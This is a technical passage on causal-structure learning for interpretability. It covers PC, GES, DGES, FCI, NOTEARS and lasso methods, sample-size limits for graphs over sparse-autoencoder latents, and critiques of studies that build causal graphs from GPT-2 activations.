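The third shape is the most worrying for interpretability because information in a network often takes many parallel routes. Its smallest case is the diamond in the section on GES, where the bound is already 47% at λ = 0.1.

PC needs only the partial correlations involved in finding edges and colliders to be large. For the ring, this weaker condition lowers the bound from 37% to 25% at λ = 0.01, but for the parallel intermediaries it makes no difference. The tree's bound involves no cancellation and is the chance that at least one of the nine edges is weak, which would be a problem for any method. The figures depend on the uniform weights. If weights ranged from −2 to 2, the bounds for λ = 0.1 would become those for λ = 0.05. Trained networks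 don't draw their weights this way, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often PC fails on activations. They do show that near-violations can be common even when exact violations have probability zero.

A weak correlation can lead to wrong edge directions as well as missing edges. Faltenbacher and colleagues consider a chain X → Y → Z with weights of 0.2, where X and Z have a correlation of only 0.04. With 500 rows, a test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about 86% of the time while usually detecting the other two. PC would then remove the edge between X and Z without conditioning on Y, and would wrongly make Y a collider (X → Y ← Z). Faltenbacher and colleagues report that the test usually misses the correlation even with 10,000 rows, but this would require a far stricter test than the 5% level. GES compares the chain with the collider directly, and if it finds both edges,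 it would choose the chain about two times in three.

*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) compares strong faithfulness with a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, which concerns only sets of three variables that are all joined to each other. K-triangle-faithfulness allows weak edges, as long as the relevant correlations are not much smaller than the edges. The cancellation among A, B and C also violates this assumption, because an edge of 0.4 comes with a correlation of zero.

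### Searching with deterministic relations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, adapted GES to data where some variables are exact functions of others. They argue that determinism breaks even the relaxed versions of faithfulness, so they rely on a different assumption. It holds that the true equivalence class has fewer edges than any other class that satisfies the causal Markov condition. Their algorithm, determinism-aware GES (DGES), has three phases:

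1. Find the smallest sets of variables in which one is an exact function of the others.
2. Run GES with a small constant added to the variance. Whenever a variable's parents determine either end of a proposed edge, ignore the apparent independence and keep the edge.
3. Search exhaustively among the variables in these sets and their neighbours, and remove the redundant edges left by the second phase.

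Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DGES finds the correct equivalence class for edges outside the deterministic sets and for edges that connect those sets to other variables. The guarantee does not cover edges within a set. It also requires each outside variable to have fewer parents in any one set than the size of that set minus one. Suppose V3 = V1 + V2. If V4 depends only on V3, DGES can identify that edge, because any alternative needs two parents. If V4 depends on both V2 and V3, then V1 and V2 fit equally well as its parents, because V3 can be replaced with V1 + V2.

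This condition excludes the chain at the start of the section. X and Y form a set of two, so the condition requires that no variable outside the set have a parent in it. Y is a parent of Z, so the theorem does not cover the edge from Y to Z.

A census example with 3,000 records and five variables shows both the benefit and the limits of DGES. The variables include annual income and an adjusted income equal to annual income times a constant. PC joined the two incomes to each other but to nothing else. GES kept them connected to the other variables but drew arrows from both incomes to sex. DGES avoided these arrows and drew one from sex to adjusted income. However, it also drew an arrow from adjusted income to annual income, the reverse of how the adjustment works. Yang and colleagues note that the direction between two variables in a linear deterministic relation cannot be determined from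 observations.

In simulations with up to 16 variables, DGES and an exhaustive search generally outperformed GES. Sixteen is well below the 64 latents of Meherab and colleagues, and DGES's exhaustive phase requires a lot of computation when there are many deterministic sets. The Python package causal-learn skips that phase by default, according to its *DGES* documentation, so users may get the redundant edges that the phase is meant to remove.

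The package detects exact linear relations by checking whether any eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is almost zero relative to the others, with a default threshold of 10⁻⁶. Two latents with a correlation of 0.99 have an eigenvalue ratio of 0.005, so the package would treat them as ordinary variables. Yet in the earlier example, near-duplicates with the same correlation made an independence test remove both edges to A. Determinism is usually only approximate because the table omits some inputs, and these omissions are also a reason not to use DGES, which assumes causal sufficiency.

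### Algorithms that allow hidden variables

Other algorithms drop causal sufficiency instead. The best known is fast causal inference (FCI), which is based on PC. A DAG over the measured variables cannot show that a hidden variable affects two of them, so FCI uses more kinds of edge. On an edge between A and B, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A. Arrowheads at both ends (A ↔ B) mean that neither causes the other and the dependence comes from a hidden common cause. A circle at B means that the data do not determine whether B causes A.

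FCI needs other variables to detect a hidden cause. Given only two correlated latents, it returns an edge with circles at both ends. Suppose that A affects B, D affects C, and a hidden variable affects both B and C. A and C are independent but become dependent given B, so B is a collider and the edge between B and C has an arrowhead at B. By the same argument with D, the edge also has an arrowhead at C, so FCI returns B ↔ C. PC's orientation rules would give this edge conflicting directions.

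Layer order makes the test easier. Suppose latents A, B and C come from successive layers, A affects B, and B seems to affect C. If A and C are independent given B, then under faithfulness no hidden cause affects both B and C, because conditioning on B would otherwise make A and C dependent. For example, suppose A affects B by 0.6, B affects C by 0.4, and a hidden variable affects B and C by 0.5 each. With all variances equal to 1, the partial correlation of A and C given B is −0.25, which is easy to detect with 500 rows.

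However, A may also affect C directly, because the residual stream carries A's output past B. A and C would then be dependent given B whether or not they share a hidden cause. If most latents have such direct effects and share many hidden causes, few pairs will be independent whatever we condition on, and FCI will leave many circles, making its output accurate but not very informative. FCI also assumes faithfulness, so determinism and cancellation can cause errors in it as they do in PC.

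There are also score-based methods that allow hidden variables. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) mentions an extension of GES by Tom Claassen and Ioan Gabriel Bucur. Yang and colleagues allow deterministic relations as well as hidden common causes. Their method treats each measured variable as a mixture of independent sources and requires that these sources can be separated, for example because they are not Gaussian. It also requires linear relations, and each variable must contain at least one source that is missing from each of its direct causes. A latent that also takes input from other tokens plausibly meets this last requirement, but attention and MLPs are not linear.

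### A graph of dependence

The remaining option is to give up the causal claim, as Yin and colleagues do when they present their regression as a map of dependence. An edge between two latents with a hidden common cause is then no longer an error, because the latents are dependent. If an edge stands for correlation, the missing edge between A and C in the cancellation example is not an error either.

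Under this interpretation, the graph no longer predicts what happens when an experimenter changes a latent, which is usually why interpretability researchers want a graph. Arrows from earlier to later layers still show the order of computation, but they no longer show influence. The graph is also not necessarily conservative, because a text's topic can create strong dependencies between latents that have no effect on each other. Yin and colleagues call theirs conservative because the penalty in their regression removes weak dependencies, but that does not rule out these strong ones.

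Determinism also remains a problem. When one column is the sum of two others, different sets of regression coefficients can give the same prediction, and the scale of the columns may determine which set a sparsity penalty favors. A missing edge therefore doesn't show that two latents are unrelated. A map of this kind is most useful as a list of candidate edges for activation patching, ideally alongside some pairs that the map leaves unconnected.

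## How many samples the search needs

An edge that represents only dependence is still wrong if it comes from chance. With 300 prompts, the measured correlation between two unrelated latents is typically about 0.06 away from zero. Since 64 latents form 2,016 pairs, some unrelated pairs will look related.

### The weakest edge that BIC adds

With Gaussian BIC, a new edge between variables with partial correlation r raises the score if −(n/2) ln(1 − r²) exceeds the penalty of (1/2) ln n. Rearranging gives

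r² > 1 − n^(−1/n).

The threshold for r is about 0.137 with 300 rows and 0.030 with 10,000. Nandy, Hauser and Maathuis (2015), in *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning*, derive the same relation and point out that it makes GES a sequence of conditional independence tests, much like PC. Users of PC choose the significance level of these tests, while in GES it depends on the number of rows. If two variables are independent, −n ln(1 − r²) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The probability that the pair passes the threshold is therefore roughly the probability that such a variable exceeds ln n, which is about 0.017 with 300 rows.

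An edge whose true correlation equals the threshold passes only about half the time, because the sample value is as likely to fall below it as above. Finding an edge reliably takes a stronger correlation:

| Rows | Weakest correlation added | True correlation found 90% of the time | Chance that an independent pair passes | Expected false pairs out of 2,016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.137 | 0.21 | 1.7% | 34 |
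| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.12 | 0.9% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.24% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.07% | 1.4 |

The last column counts the pairs that would raise the score of an empty graph if all 64 variables were independent. GES later reconsiders the remaining pairs with different sets of parents, which gives each more chances to raise the score, so its final graph could contain somewhat more false edges than this count. If the true graph had 64 edges and GES found them all, at least a third of the edges in its output would be false.

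The chance of a false edge between a given pair of variables falls only as roughly 1/√(n ln n), where n is the number of rows, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. With 64 independent variables, reducing the expected number of false edges to one requires about 186,000 rows.

### Stronger penalties

BIC's penalty per edge ignores how many edges the search could have chosen from. The extended BIC adds a term for this. Rina Foygel and Mathias Drton's 2010 version for Gaussian graphs is, in the notation used for GES,

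S_γ(G) = ln L(G) − (k/2) ln n − 2γ k ln p,

where k is the number of edges, p is the number of variables, and γ lies between 0 (ordinary BIC) and 1. They designed it for undirected graphs, but GES can use it too. It charges a fixed amount per edge, and all DAGs in an equivalence class have the same number of edges, so the score remains score equivalent.

A simpler option is to raise the multiplier α on the ordinary penalty. With 300 rows and 64 variables, the choices compare as follows:

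| Score | Weakest correlation added | Expected false pairs | Chance of finding a correlation of 0.2 | Chance of finding a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 0.137 | 34 | 87% | over 99% |
| BIC with α = 2 | 0.193 | 1.5 | 55% | 98% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.4 | 40% | 94% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 11% | 73% |

A weak penalty may be reasonable if a researcher plans to test each edge by activation patching, because a false edge then wastes only one experiment. A graph published without such tests needs a stronger penalty. The choice matters less with 10,000 rows, because even γ = 1 only raises the threshold from 0.030 to 0.051.

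### Latents that rarely fire

These calculations assume Gaussian variables, and sparse latents need more data. Suppose two independent latents each fire on 15 of 300 prompts (5%). They fire together on 300 × 0.05² = 0.75 prompts on average, so nearly all the evidence about their relation comes from zero, one or two prompts.

If each latent is either on or off, two latents that are on for k of the same prompts have a correlation of (k − 0.75)/14.25. Three shared prompts give a correlation of 0.158, which is enough for Gaussian BIC to add an edge. If each latent is on for 15 random prompts, about 3.2% of pairs share at least three. That is nearly twice the false-edge rate for Gaussian variables, and it would produce about 65 false edges among 64 latents. BIC for on/off values requires at least four shared prompts, which reduces the number of false edges to about 8.

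Real relations are also harder to detect. If two latents each fire at rate q and fire together m times as often as chance predicts, their correlation is

r = (m − 1) q / (1 − q).

If two latents each fire on 5% of prompts, and fire together twice as often as chance, their correlation is only 0.053, and it takes about 2,900 rows to pass the Gaussian BIC threshold. If they each fire on 1% of prompts, the correlation is 0.010 and it takes about 114,000 rows. Latents that never fire together are just as hard to identify. At a 5% firing rate, their correlation is −0.053, and with 300 prompts, 45% of independent pairs never fire together either.

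Relations among three latents are even harder to detect. If three independent latents each fire on 5% of prompts, all three will fire together on an average of 0.04 out of 300 prompts, so the data provide almost no evidence of how two causes combine. A researcher could collect prompts that trigger the chosen latents, but this can create the selection effects described earlier.

### Dependent tokens

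Using tokens as rows increases n, but tokens from the same prompt partly repeat each other. Suppose there are N prompts of m tokens, and any two tokens in a prompt have a correlation of ρ_A in latent A and ρ_B in latent B. If the two latents are independent of each other, the correlation between them varies from sample to sample as if the number of rows were

n_eff = mN / (1 + (m − 1) ρ_A ρ_B).

Suppose there are 300 prompts of 100 tokens, and the correlation between tokens in the same prompt is 0.3 for both variables. The 30,000 rows then carry about as much information as 3,000 independent rows. BIC with n = 30,000 adds an edge when the absolute correlation exceeds 0.0185, but chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.0182. About 31% of independent pairs would pass, or about 620 of the 2,016 pairs, compared with fewer than three if the tokens were independent.

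One remedy is to replace n with n_eff in both terms of the score, which raises the threshold to 0.051 in this example. Each pair of latents has its own n_eff, but using a different value for each pair could break score equivalence, so a researcher would need one value for the whole graph, preferably a low one. Prompts written from a common template may need a similar correction.

### Consistency with many variables

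The original guarantee for GES holds the number of variables fixed while the number of rows grows. This is little comfort to someone with more latents than prompts. Nandy and colleagues prove a high-dimensional version, in which the number of variables may grow as any fixed power of n and GES still recovers the correct equivalence class with a probability that approaches one. They assume that:

- the rows are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution that is faithful to a DAG;
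- the largest number of neighbours of any variable grows as a lower power of n than n itself;
- the insertion phase does not give any variable far more edges than the true graph does;
- the nonzero partial correlations stay above a bound that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n (a form of strong faithfulness), and all partial correlations stay below some constant less than 1.

The third condition is hard to check because it depends on the sizes of the correlations as well as the graph. Nandy and colleagues show that it holds in some simple cases, such as graphs made of small, separate groups of variables. The upper limit in the fourth condition excludes the deterministic relations that are common among activations.

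The theorem also mostly excludes ordinary BIC. In the notation of Nandy and colleagues, λ is the penalty per edge divided by n, and d limits how many edges the insertion phase may give one variable. The proof requires d ln p / (nλ) to shrink to zero. BIC has λ = ln n / (2n), so the expression becomes 2d ln p / ln n. If p grows as a power of n, ln p / ln n is constant and the expression doesn't shrink. The proof instead uses a penalty based on the lower bound for the nonzero partial correlations, which puts the threshold at just under half that bound. Nobody knows such a bound for a neural network's activations, so the theorem shows that a suitable penalty exists but doesn't give its value.

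### What simulations show

Nandy and colleagues also simulated sparse graphs with more variables than rows, from 300 variables with 100 rows to 2,400 variables with 400 rows. GES and PC both became more accurate as the numbers of variables and rows grew together. GES was more accurate than PC in the three settings where GES ran, but it was too slow for 2,400 variables.

This seems to conflict with Ejaz and Bareinboim's earlier results, in which PC made fewer errors than GES with 100 variables and 500 rows. The penalty may explain much of the difference. Nandy and colleagues compared the algorithms over a range of penalties and significance levels, so their result for GES did not depend on one setting. With ordinary BIC and 500 rows, adding an edge would improve the score by chance for about 60 of the roughly 4,750 unconnected pairs in a graph like Ejaz and Bareinboim's. GES may therefore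 rank edges well and still keep too many of them.

For larger problems, Nandy and colleagues propose adaptively restricted GES (ARGES). It first estimates which pairs of variables remain dependent given all the others, for example with a penalised regression of each variable on the rest, and then mostly limits GES to those pairs. A strict limit can give the wrong graph even with unlimited data, because GES sometimes has to add an edge that it later deletes, as it did with A and D in the diamond. ARGES therefore also allows an edge between two variables that share a neighbour in the current graph but are not themselves joined. In the simulations, this allowance made almost no difference. ARGES was about as accurate as GES and handled 2,400 variables.

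In Nazaret and Blei's simulations, GES sometimes became less accurate beyond 10,000 rows. The unneeded edges probably reflect real but indirect dependences, which pass the threshold, which falls as n grows, before the search has found the parents that would explain them. Chance correlations cannot explain the decline because they become rarer with more data. With 50 variables, GES did best with α at about 10, which at 10,000 rows raises the threshold from 0.030 to about 0.096. XGES improved steadily with more data, so a large sample is most useful with a search that deletes edges early.

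### Sample sizes for continuous optimisation

The theorems above describe the large-sample limit and give no error bound at a particular sample size. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (Deng, Lee and Aragam, 2026) gives a finite-sample result for methods like NOTEARS, which fit all edge weights by gradient descent. In the paper's model, each variable depends on a weighted sum of its parents through a fixed function. One version is a logistic model for binary data, which could describe latents recorded as on or off.

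One theorem guarantees that, for p variables and n rows of data, every global minimum of the objective gives an order of the variables that fits one of the sparsest graphs able to produce the data, with probability at least 1 − 2/(pn). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error in the weights, averaged per variable, is of order p/n, and the weakest edge weight must exceed a multiple of p²/√n. The number of rows must also grow roughly as p⁴, which is about 17 million for 64 variables. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so this figure shows how the requirement grows and is not a minimum sample size.

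The result holds for the objective, but it doesn't guarantee what the software returns, because a gradient-based solver may stop at one of the objective's local minima. The theorem also assumes independent rows and excludes variables that are exact linear functions of others.

In simulations, the method did well with far fewer rows than p⁴. On binary data with 5,000 rows and up to 50 variables, it made fewer errors overall than PC and fast GES, and with ten variables it nearly always beat random graphs with the same number of edges. However, Deng and colleagues generated these data from the same kind of model they fitted. Larger graphs needed more rows to reach the same number of errors, and rare latents would probably need even more.

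### Resampling and stable edges

A researcher who doesn't know the true graph can still check how much the output depends on the particular sample. The bootstrap samples the original rows with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, then runs the search again. After a few hundred repetitions, each edge has a frequency, the share of runs in which it appears. If the rows are tokens, the researcher should resample whole prompts.

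Bootstrap graphs usually have too many edges, because resampling adds noise to correlations that already contain sampling noise. With 64 mutually independent variables and 300 rows, about 184 pairs would pass the BIC threshold in a typical bootstrap dataset, compared with 34 in the original. The union of all the bootstrap graphs is therefore a poor estimate. An edge that appears in 50% of the graphs also has weak support, because a pair reaches that frequency when its original correlation is about 0.137, the BIC threshold. Requiring a frequency of 80% works like raising the threshold to about 0.19, which would leave 2.5 false pairs on average.

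A relation can be present and still have a low frequency if its edge switches between near-duplicate latents from run to run, as in the earlier example. Each edge then appears in only some of the runs and looks unstable. Merging the near-duplicates before the search, or counting edges to either one together, avoids this.

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, turns such frequencies into a limit on false discoveries. It runs the search on many random halves of the data and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share π of the runs. If the search selects q of M candidate edges on average, the expected number of false edges kept is at most

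q² / ((2π − 1) M).

The bound assumes that the search does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any false edge. With 2,016 candidates and π = 0.9, keeping the bound on the expected number of false edges below one requires a penalty strong enough to limit each run to about 40 edges. If a method selected 226 edges per run, the number in Meherab and colleagues' smallest graph, the bound would be about 32 false edges.

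Neither procedure can detect an error that every resample shares. In the earlier example, an omitted feature gives two latents a correlation of 0.25 although neither affects the other. With 500 rows, the false edge between them would appear in over 99% of bootstrap runs, and more data would make it more stable. The negative correlation between opposite latents that represent one quantity would persist across resamples in the same way. Resampling the rows also keeps the autoencoder fixed, so it doesn't test whether the edge would reappear after retraining.

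Faltenbacher and colleagues use subsets of the data to help separate sampling errors from violated assumptions. On each subset, they compute their score for disagreement between PC's tests and its output. A disagreement that disappears as the subsets grow probably comes from sampling, while one that persists points to a violated assumption.

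## Graphs that have been learned from model activations and concepts

No published study seems to have run GES directly on a language model's activations. The closest studies apply it to labels for human concepts or to hidden variables that a statistical model estimates. Studies that start from activations use other algorithms, so the guarantees for GES don't cover their graphs. Hidden common causes and small samples still affect those graphs just as much.

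The general idea is older than the current work on language models. In 2018, Michael Harradon and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of image classifiers, treated the autoencoders' outputs as concepts, and built a Bayesian causal model over them to explain the classifiers' decisions. Three recent studies of language models, whose data earlier sections described, get the directions of their arrows in different ways:

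| Study | Variables | Rows behind one graph | Method | Source of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meherab and colleagues | 64 latents from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium | 300 prompts | Regression with a penalty on loops | The fit to the data |
| Yin and colleagues | 32,768 latents from each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers | 8,551 sentences | Sparse regression | Layer order |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 latents trained to detect symptoms | 12 runs of 25 steps | Independence tests | Time order |

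### GES on labels and on estimated variables

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use GES to design networks that predict human concepts, such as "smoker" and "bronchitis", and compute each concept from its causes along a fixed graph. To find the graph, they run GES on a table that labels every training example for every concept. If no labels exist, a language model proposes the concepts and an image-text model labels the examples. GES returns a CPDAG. A language model with access to relevant documents then either directs each undirected edge or deletes it as spurious. They repeat this query ten times per edge and keep the most frequent answer.

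An undirected edge means only that its direction is unsettled. Deleting some edges makes sense if hidden common causes may have produced them, but hidden causes can produce directed edges too, and the language model doesn't check those. The larger limitation for interpretability is that the graph describes diseases and symptoms. The network follows the graph because its designers built it to, so the method can't show how an existing network works.

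Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, apply GES to variables that nobody has labelled. They assume that K hidden on/off variables, such as the skills a pupil has mastered, affect one another along a DAG and produce the recorded data, such as test answers. In the simplest version, each recorded variable j depends on the hidden variables z through

η_j = β_j0 + Σ_k β_jk z_k,

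where many of the coefficients are zero. The method first estimates these coefficients and the probability of each combination of hidden values. It then draws artificial rows from those probabilities and runs GES on them.

A researcher can draw any number of artificial rows, but too many will produce false edges. Suppose two hidden variables are independent and the fitted model gives them a correlation of 0.03 by chance. With 1,000 artificial rows, the BIC threshold is 0.083, so GES will usually ignore the correlation. With 100,000 rows, the threshold is 0.011, and GES will add an edge because of the estimation error. Zhang and colleagues prove that GES still finds the correct equivalence class in the limit, provided the number of artificial rows is matched to how fast the first step's estimates improve.

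Under their conditions, the recorded data also determine the hidden variables, apart from their order. Sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. But the model assigns a probability to each of the 2^K combinations of hidden values. With 64 latents, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so in this form the method suits much smaller sets of variables.

### Acyclicity as a penalty

NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each possible arrow i → j a weight W_ij and replaces the search over graphs with a single optimisation. Meherab and colleagues use this approach on a table C, which has one row per prompt and one column per latent. They minimise

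‖C − CW‖² + λ₁ Σ |W_ij| + λ₂ h(W).

The first term measures how badly the other latents predict each latent. The second favours graphs with few arrows. Without the third, the best fit would usually include arrows in both directions between correlated latents, so h(W) penalises loops:

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − M.

Here W ∘ W contains the squared weights, M is the number of latents, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Squaring the weights makes them non-negative, so that loops with opposite signs can't cancel. If one multiplies W ∘ W by itself k times, entry i on the diagonal adds up the products of squared weights along every route of k arrows from latent i back to itself. The matrix exponential combines all route lengths:

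h(W) = Σ_k tr((W ∘ W)^k) / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

This sum is zero exactly when the graph is a DAG, meaning that no route leads back to its start. For two latents with weights a and b in opposite directions, h is approximately a²b².

The penalty is smooth, so gradient descent can use it. NOTEARS raises the weight on the penalty until the loops have almost disappeared and then deletes weak arrows. DAGMA, by Kevin Bello and colleagues (2022), uses the logarithm of a determinant instead:

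h(W) = −ln det(sI − W ∘ W) + M ln s,

where I is the identity matrix and s is a positive constant. With two latents and s = 1, this equals −ln(1 − a²b²). It is close to the NOTEARS penalty for weak loops, but it grows without limit as ab approaches 1.

Meherab and colleagues attribute their penalty to DAGMA, but they give the NOTEARS formula. They keep λ₂ fixed at 0.05. After training, h(W) is between 0.00051 and 0.00057 for the three datasets, which they call effectively zero at 32-bit precision. However, 32-bit numbers near 64 are only about 0.000008 apart, so the remaining violation is more than 60 times that spacing.

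A violation of 0.0005 could come from real loops, such as one pair of latents with weights of 0.15 in both directions, or about 80 pairs with weights of 0.05. All of these weights exceed 0.01, the level above which the study counts an arrow when it evaluates the graph. The penalty also does little to remove such loops. At weights of 0.15, the sparsity term (λ₁ = 0.02) pushes each weight toward zero about 60 times as strongly as the loop penalty does. The graphs may therefore contain loops, and checking for them after removing the weak arrows would show whether they do.

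The graphs are also less sparse than the reported densities of 5.5% to 6.3% suggest. Those densities divide the number of arrows by 64², which counts both directions for every pair of latents and an arrow from each latent to itself. A DAG over 64 latents can have at most 2,016 arrows, so the graphs' 226 to 260 arrows are 11% to 13% of the maximum.

### The Causal Fidelity Score

Meherab and colleagues evaluate their graphs with a measure they call the Causal Fidelity Score. It compares the 20 latents with the most outgoing arrows with 20 random latents. For each latent i, they compute an effect Δ_i by setting its column to zero and measuring the average change in the values predicted for the latents it points to. The score is the average of

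min(Δ_chosen / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10)

over the 20 pairs. A score of 1 is supposed to represent chance. The graphs average 5.65, compared with 1.03 for a random baseline.

The predicted values come from CW, the fitted regression, and not from GPT-2. Zeroing latent i changes the prediction for latent j on prompt n by c_ni W_ij, where c_ni is the value of latent i on that prompt. The effect therefore simplifies to

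Δ_i = (average weight of i's outgoing arrows) × (sum of i's values over all prompts).

A latent gets a large Δ if it fires strongly and the regression gave it large weights. Both are known once the graph is fitted, so calculating Δ adds no evidence about the effect of changing the latent in the model. All 64 latents come from the same layer, so setting one of them inside GPT-2 would leave the others unchanged, and every Δ would be zero.

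Comparisons with latents that have no outgoing arrows also raise the ratio. A random latent without outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001, so the ratio usually reaches its cap of 10. If 52% of the random latents had no outgoing arrows, and the chosen latents were no better than the rest, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1, or about 5.7. Only positive weights above 0.01 count, so a latent whose arrows are all negative is also treated as having none.

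Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap for this reason. They conclude that the reported score is a lower bound, since a higher cap would raise it. But the increase would reflect the arbitrary value of 0.001, not a stronger effect. They also suggest a better comparison, drawing the random latents only from those with at least one outgoing arrow.

The random baseline is hard to reconcile with the formula. If half of the latents had no outgoing arrows, comparing random latents would give a score of roughly 2.75 or more, because a quarter of the pairs would reach the cap. The reported baseline is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 for all three datasets, even though their graphs differ. This suggests that the baseline does not depend on the graphs.

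Two other baselines choose latents by activation size, which scores 2.48, or by variance, which scores 3.38. The variance baseline is named after ROME, a method for locating facts in a model, but doesn't use ROME's procedure of corrupting the input and restoring activations. Neither baseline uses the graph to choose latents, so some of the latents it chooses may have no outgoing arrows and score zero. The main method chooses the latents with the most arrows in the same graph that the effects come from, which gives it an advantage even if the graph is wrong.

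The paper uses the same 300 prompts per dataset to train the autoencoder, fit the graph and compute the score. Significance tests over 15 runs give p-values below 0.0001, but the runs are five random seeds on each of three datasets, so the tests show that retraining gives similar scores, not that new prompts would. The paper reports the spread of the scores but not how many arrows the runs share, although its abstract describes the graphs as stable across seeds.

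Removing the penalty on loops lowers the score to about 4.2, and Meherab and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the score doesn't measure whether the order matches a known one. Allowing loops also changes the number and size of the outgoing arrows, which would be enough to change the score.

They also interpret the shapes of the graphs. The graph for LogiQA, a dataset of logic questions, looks the most like a chain, which they link to step-by-step deduction. But their histogram of prompt lengths shows that the LogiQA prompts contain almost no words, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only the nearly empty field, the graph isn't evidence about deduction.

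### Regression in layer order

If the order of the variables is known, loops are impossible from the start and the penalty is unnecessary. Yin and colleagues use this in CircuitLasso, which regresses each variable on the variables that the model computes before it. The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. In a common scaling, it chooses the coefficients a_ij for variable j by minimising

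(1/2n) Σ (x_j − Σ_i a_ij x_i)² + λ Σ_i |a_ij|,

where the outer sum in the first term runs over the n rows. The penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and the remaining ones become arrows.

In the earlier chain A → B → C, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the lasso with λ = 0.1 gives B a coefficient of 0.4 and A a coefficient of zero. It finds the right parent, but the penalty shrinks B's coefficient from its true value of 0.5. Since the order is fixed, differences in variance can't determine the directions, although they can with NOTEARS. Yin and colleagues also rescale the predictors to the same length before fitting, so that the penalty doesn't favour predictors with large values.

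Even with a known order and unlimited data, the lasso can add a false arrow. Suppose A affects D only through four intermediaries, each of which has a correlation of 0.5 with A, and all four have the same effect on D. The lasso then adds a direct arrow from A to D, because a single coefficient on A can partly replace the coefficients on all four intermediaries, which lowers the total penalty. The false coefficient is λ/3, where λ is the penalty strength, so a cut-off on the weights could remove it. Parallel routes like these also caused the most trouble for strong faithfulness.

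#### Known circuits

Yin and colleagues first test CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They compare it with EAP and EAP-ig, two methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of patching. All the methods use the same prompts, half of them normal and half altered for patching experiments. CircuitLasso's regression doesn't patch anything, but it benefits from prompts designed to vary the information the task depends on, which ordinary text might not vary as much.

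Averaged over 17 cases, the results are:

| Method | Mean SHD | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

The linear version is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. The two have the same mean and standard deviation on 11 of the 16 synthetic cases. The nonlinear version has the lowest error but takes longer than EAP-ig.

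The remaining case is the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The paper's breakdown of false and missed arrows omits it, but the averages imply an SHD of about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig and about 12 for EAP. EAP therefore did best on the only case that isn't synthetic, although it has the worst average. One case is too few to rank the methods, but the averages mostly reflect very small graphs.

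The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 arrows in total, so an empty graph would have a mean SHD of 3.3, compared with 2.35 for CircuitLasso and 2.19 for EAP-ig. CircuitLasso found about 43% of the true arrows and EAP-ig about 50%. Roughly three quarters of the arrows each method returned were correct. Nine of the circuits have just two arrows. CircuitLasso found nothing in two of these nine, while EAP-ig found one arrow in each.

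Yin and colleagues argue that missing an arrow is usually less harmful than adding a false one. That is reasonable when the goal is to list candidates to test by patching, but less reasonable when the goal is to find out whether a model has a route that bypasses a particular feature.

#### Latents in GPT-2 small

Graphs learned from sparse autoencoder latents have no known circuit to be compared with. Yin and colleagues recorded GPT-2 small's activations on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or not. They averaged each latent over the tokens of a sentence and regressed the latents of each layer on those of the layer before. Each regression has 32,768 possible parents and only 8,551 rows, so ordinary regression would have no unique solution. The lasso makes the problem manageable, but its penalty strongly influences which of several similar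 latents becomes the parent.

To choose which latents to examine, they fit another regression from the final layer to the grammaticality labels, then trace the strongest latents backwards. One path follows a latent for words ending in "-self" from layer 12 back to layer 8. This persistence is expected because the residual stream carries content forward. Other arrows run from a general latent to a more specific one, such as from a layer-10 latent for all "-self" words to a layer-11 latent for "himself".

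The starting points deserve some caution because the labels come from linguists, and GPT-2 small does not judge grammaticality when it predicts the next word. The last regression therefore describes a new classifier built on GPT-2's latents. At the chosen penalty, this classifier is right on 72.8% of test sentences. About 70% of CoLA sentences are grammatical, so always answering "grammatical" would do nearly as well. The classifier's important latents include one for hunger and thirst and another for tiredness, which have no obvious connection with grammar.

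Yin and colleagues identify two kinds of questionable arrow in their own results. They call an arrow from "eat food" in layer 8 to "hunger/thirst" in layer 9 anti-causal, because people are hungry before they eat. This objection confuses the order of events in the world with the order of computation in the model. In a network processing text about a meal, information about eating could activate a latent for hunger. The arrow may still be wrong, but the fact that hunger precedes eating in people is not evidence against it.

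Their second example is more serious. An arrow runs from a layer-11 latent for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 latent for "-self" words, which they attribute to sentences that contain both, such as "He said that himself was hungry". The sentence is a hidden common cause of both latents. Averaging over tokens makes this worse because it hides that "himself" comes before "hungry".

They do run small experiments on the text. Replacing "himself" with "him" in that sentence lowers the "-self" latent from 1.35 to zero. This supports the latent's label but doesn't test any arrow between latents. They chose the paths in their figure because people can interpret them, so the figure can't show how often the arrows make sense.

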